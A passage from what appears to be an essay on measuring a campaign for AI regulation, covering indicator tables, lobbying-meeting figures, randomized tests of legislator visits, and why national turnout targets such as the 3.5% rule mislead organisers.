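|---|---|---|
| Legislators at each level | Whether the people with votes are moving | Members may talk about AI and still oppose the bill |
| Share of new recruits still active after three months | Commitment | A loyal core can hide a fall in recruitment |
| Voters who name AI as a top issue without prompting | Importance | One incident can raise it for a few weeks |
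| AI staff who refuse work or speak out at some cost | Willingness to withdraw cooperation | Each resignation leaves fewer worried people inside |
| Declared opponents and their spending | How much support is needed | Much lobbying happens in private |

The last row is easy to neglect. The same essay cites Corporate Europe Observatory figures that 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society. A campaign that doubled civil society's meetings to 24 would feel it was making progress, but civil society would still have fewer than a third as many as industry.

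### Testing whether an action worked

Campaigners can better test whether an action works by choosing at random where to take it. The usual method, comparing what happened before and after an action that seemed to succeed, can't separate the effect of their work from that of everything else in the news. Suppose a campaign wants to know whether visits by constituents persuade legislators to support a bill. It could sort 40 undecided legislators into 20 similar pairs, toss a coin to pick one from each pair, and organise visits only to those picked. Before the visits, it would write down what counts as success, such as a public statement of support within two months.

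If six of the 20 visited legislators and two of the 20 others came out in support, that would be weak evidence that the visits worked, because eight supporters would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time even if the visits had no effect. To reliably detect a rise in support from 10% to 30%, the campaign would need about 60 legislators in each group. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so the campaign could test its methods on them first. It could also measure something that happens more often than public support, such as whether the office agrees to a meeting.

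Large marches are harder to test because a campaign holds so few. It can still test parts of a march, for example by asking supporters in some randomly chosen towns to bring a friend and seeing whether more people come, and whether they come back. The best evidence of a march's effect on a particular vote may come from asking legislators' staff afterwards what they noticed, preferably through someone who doesn't work for the campaign.

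### How a turnout target misleads

A national turnout target counts every participant equally. An extra 10,000 people in New York count for more than an extra 300 in each of the nine states with undecided senators, although only voters in those nine states can threaten to vote against those senators. The target also gives organisers a reason to broaden the message until anyone with a complaint about AI can join, which may leave nobody sure what the crowd wants.

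Measured against a target of 12 million, a march of 100,000 people falls 99% short, even if it wins over the last senator a bill needs. Volunteers who believed in the target may then give up when their campaign is going well. A campaign that reached 3.5% might make the opposite mistake and stop organizing to wait for the government to give in, as if the rule guaranteed it.

Organisers still need to know how many people came, at least so they can book enough stewards next time. They will learn more by also recording how many were new, how many lived where a vote was in doubt, and how many did something else for the campaign in the following three months.
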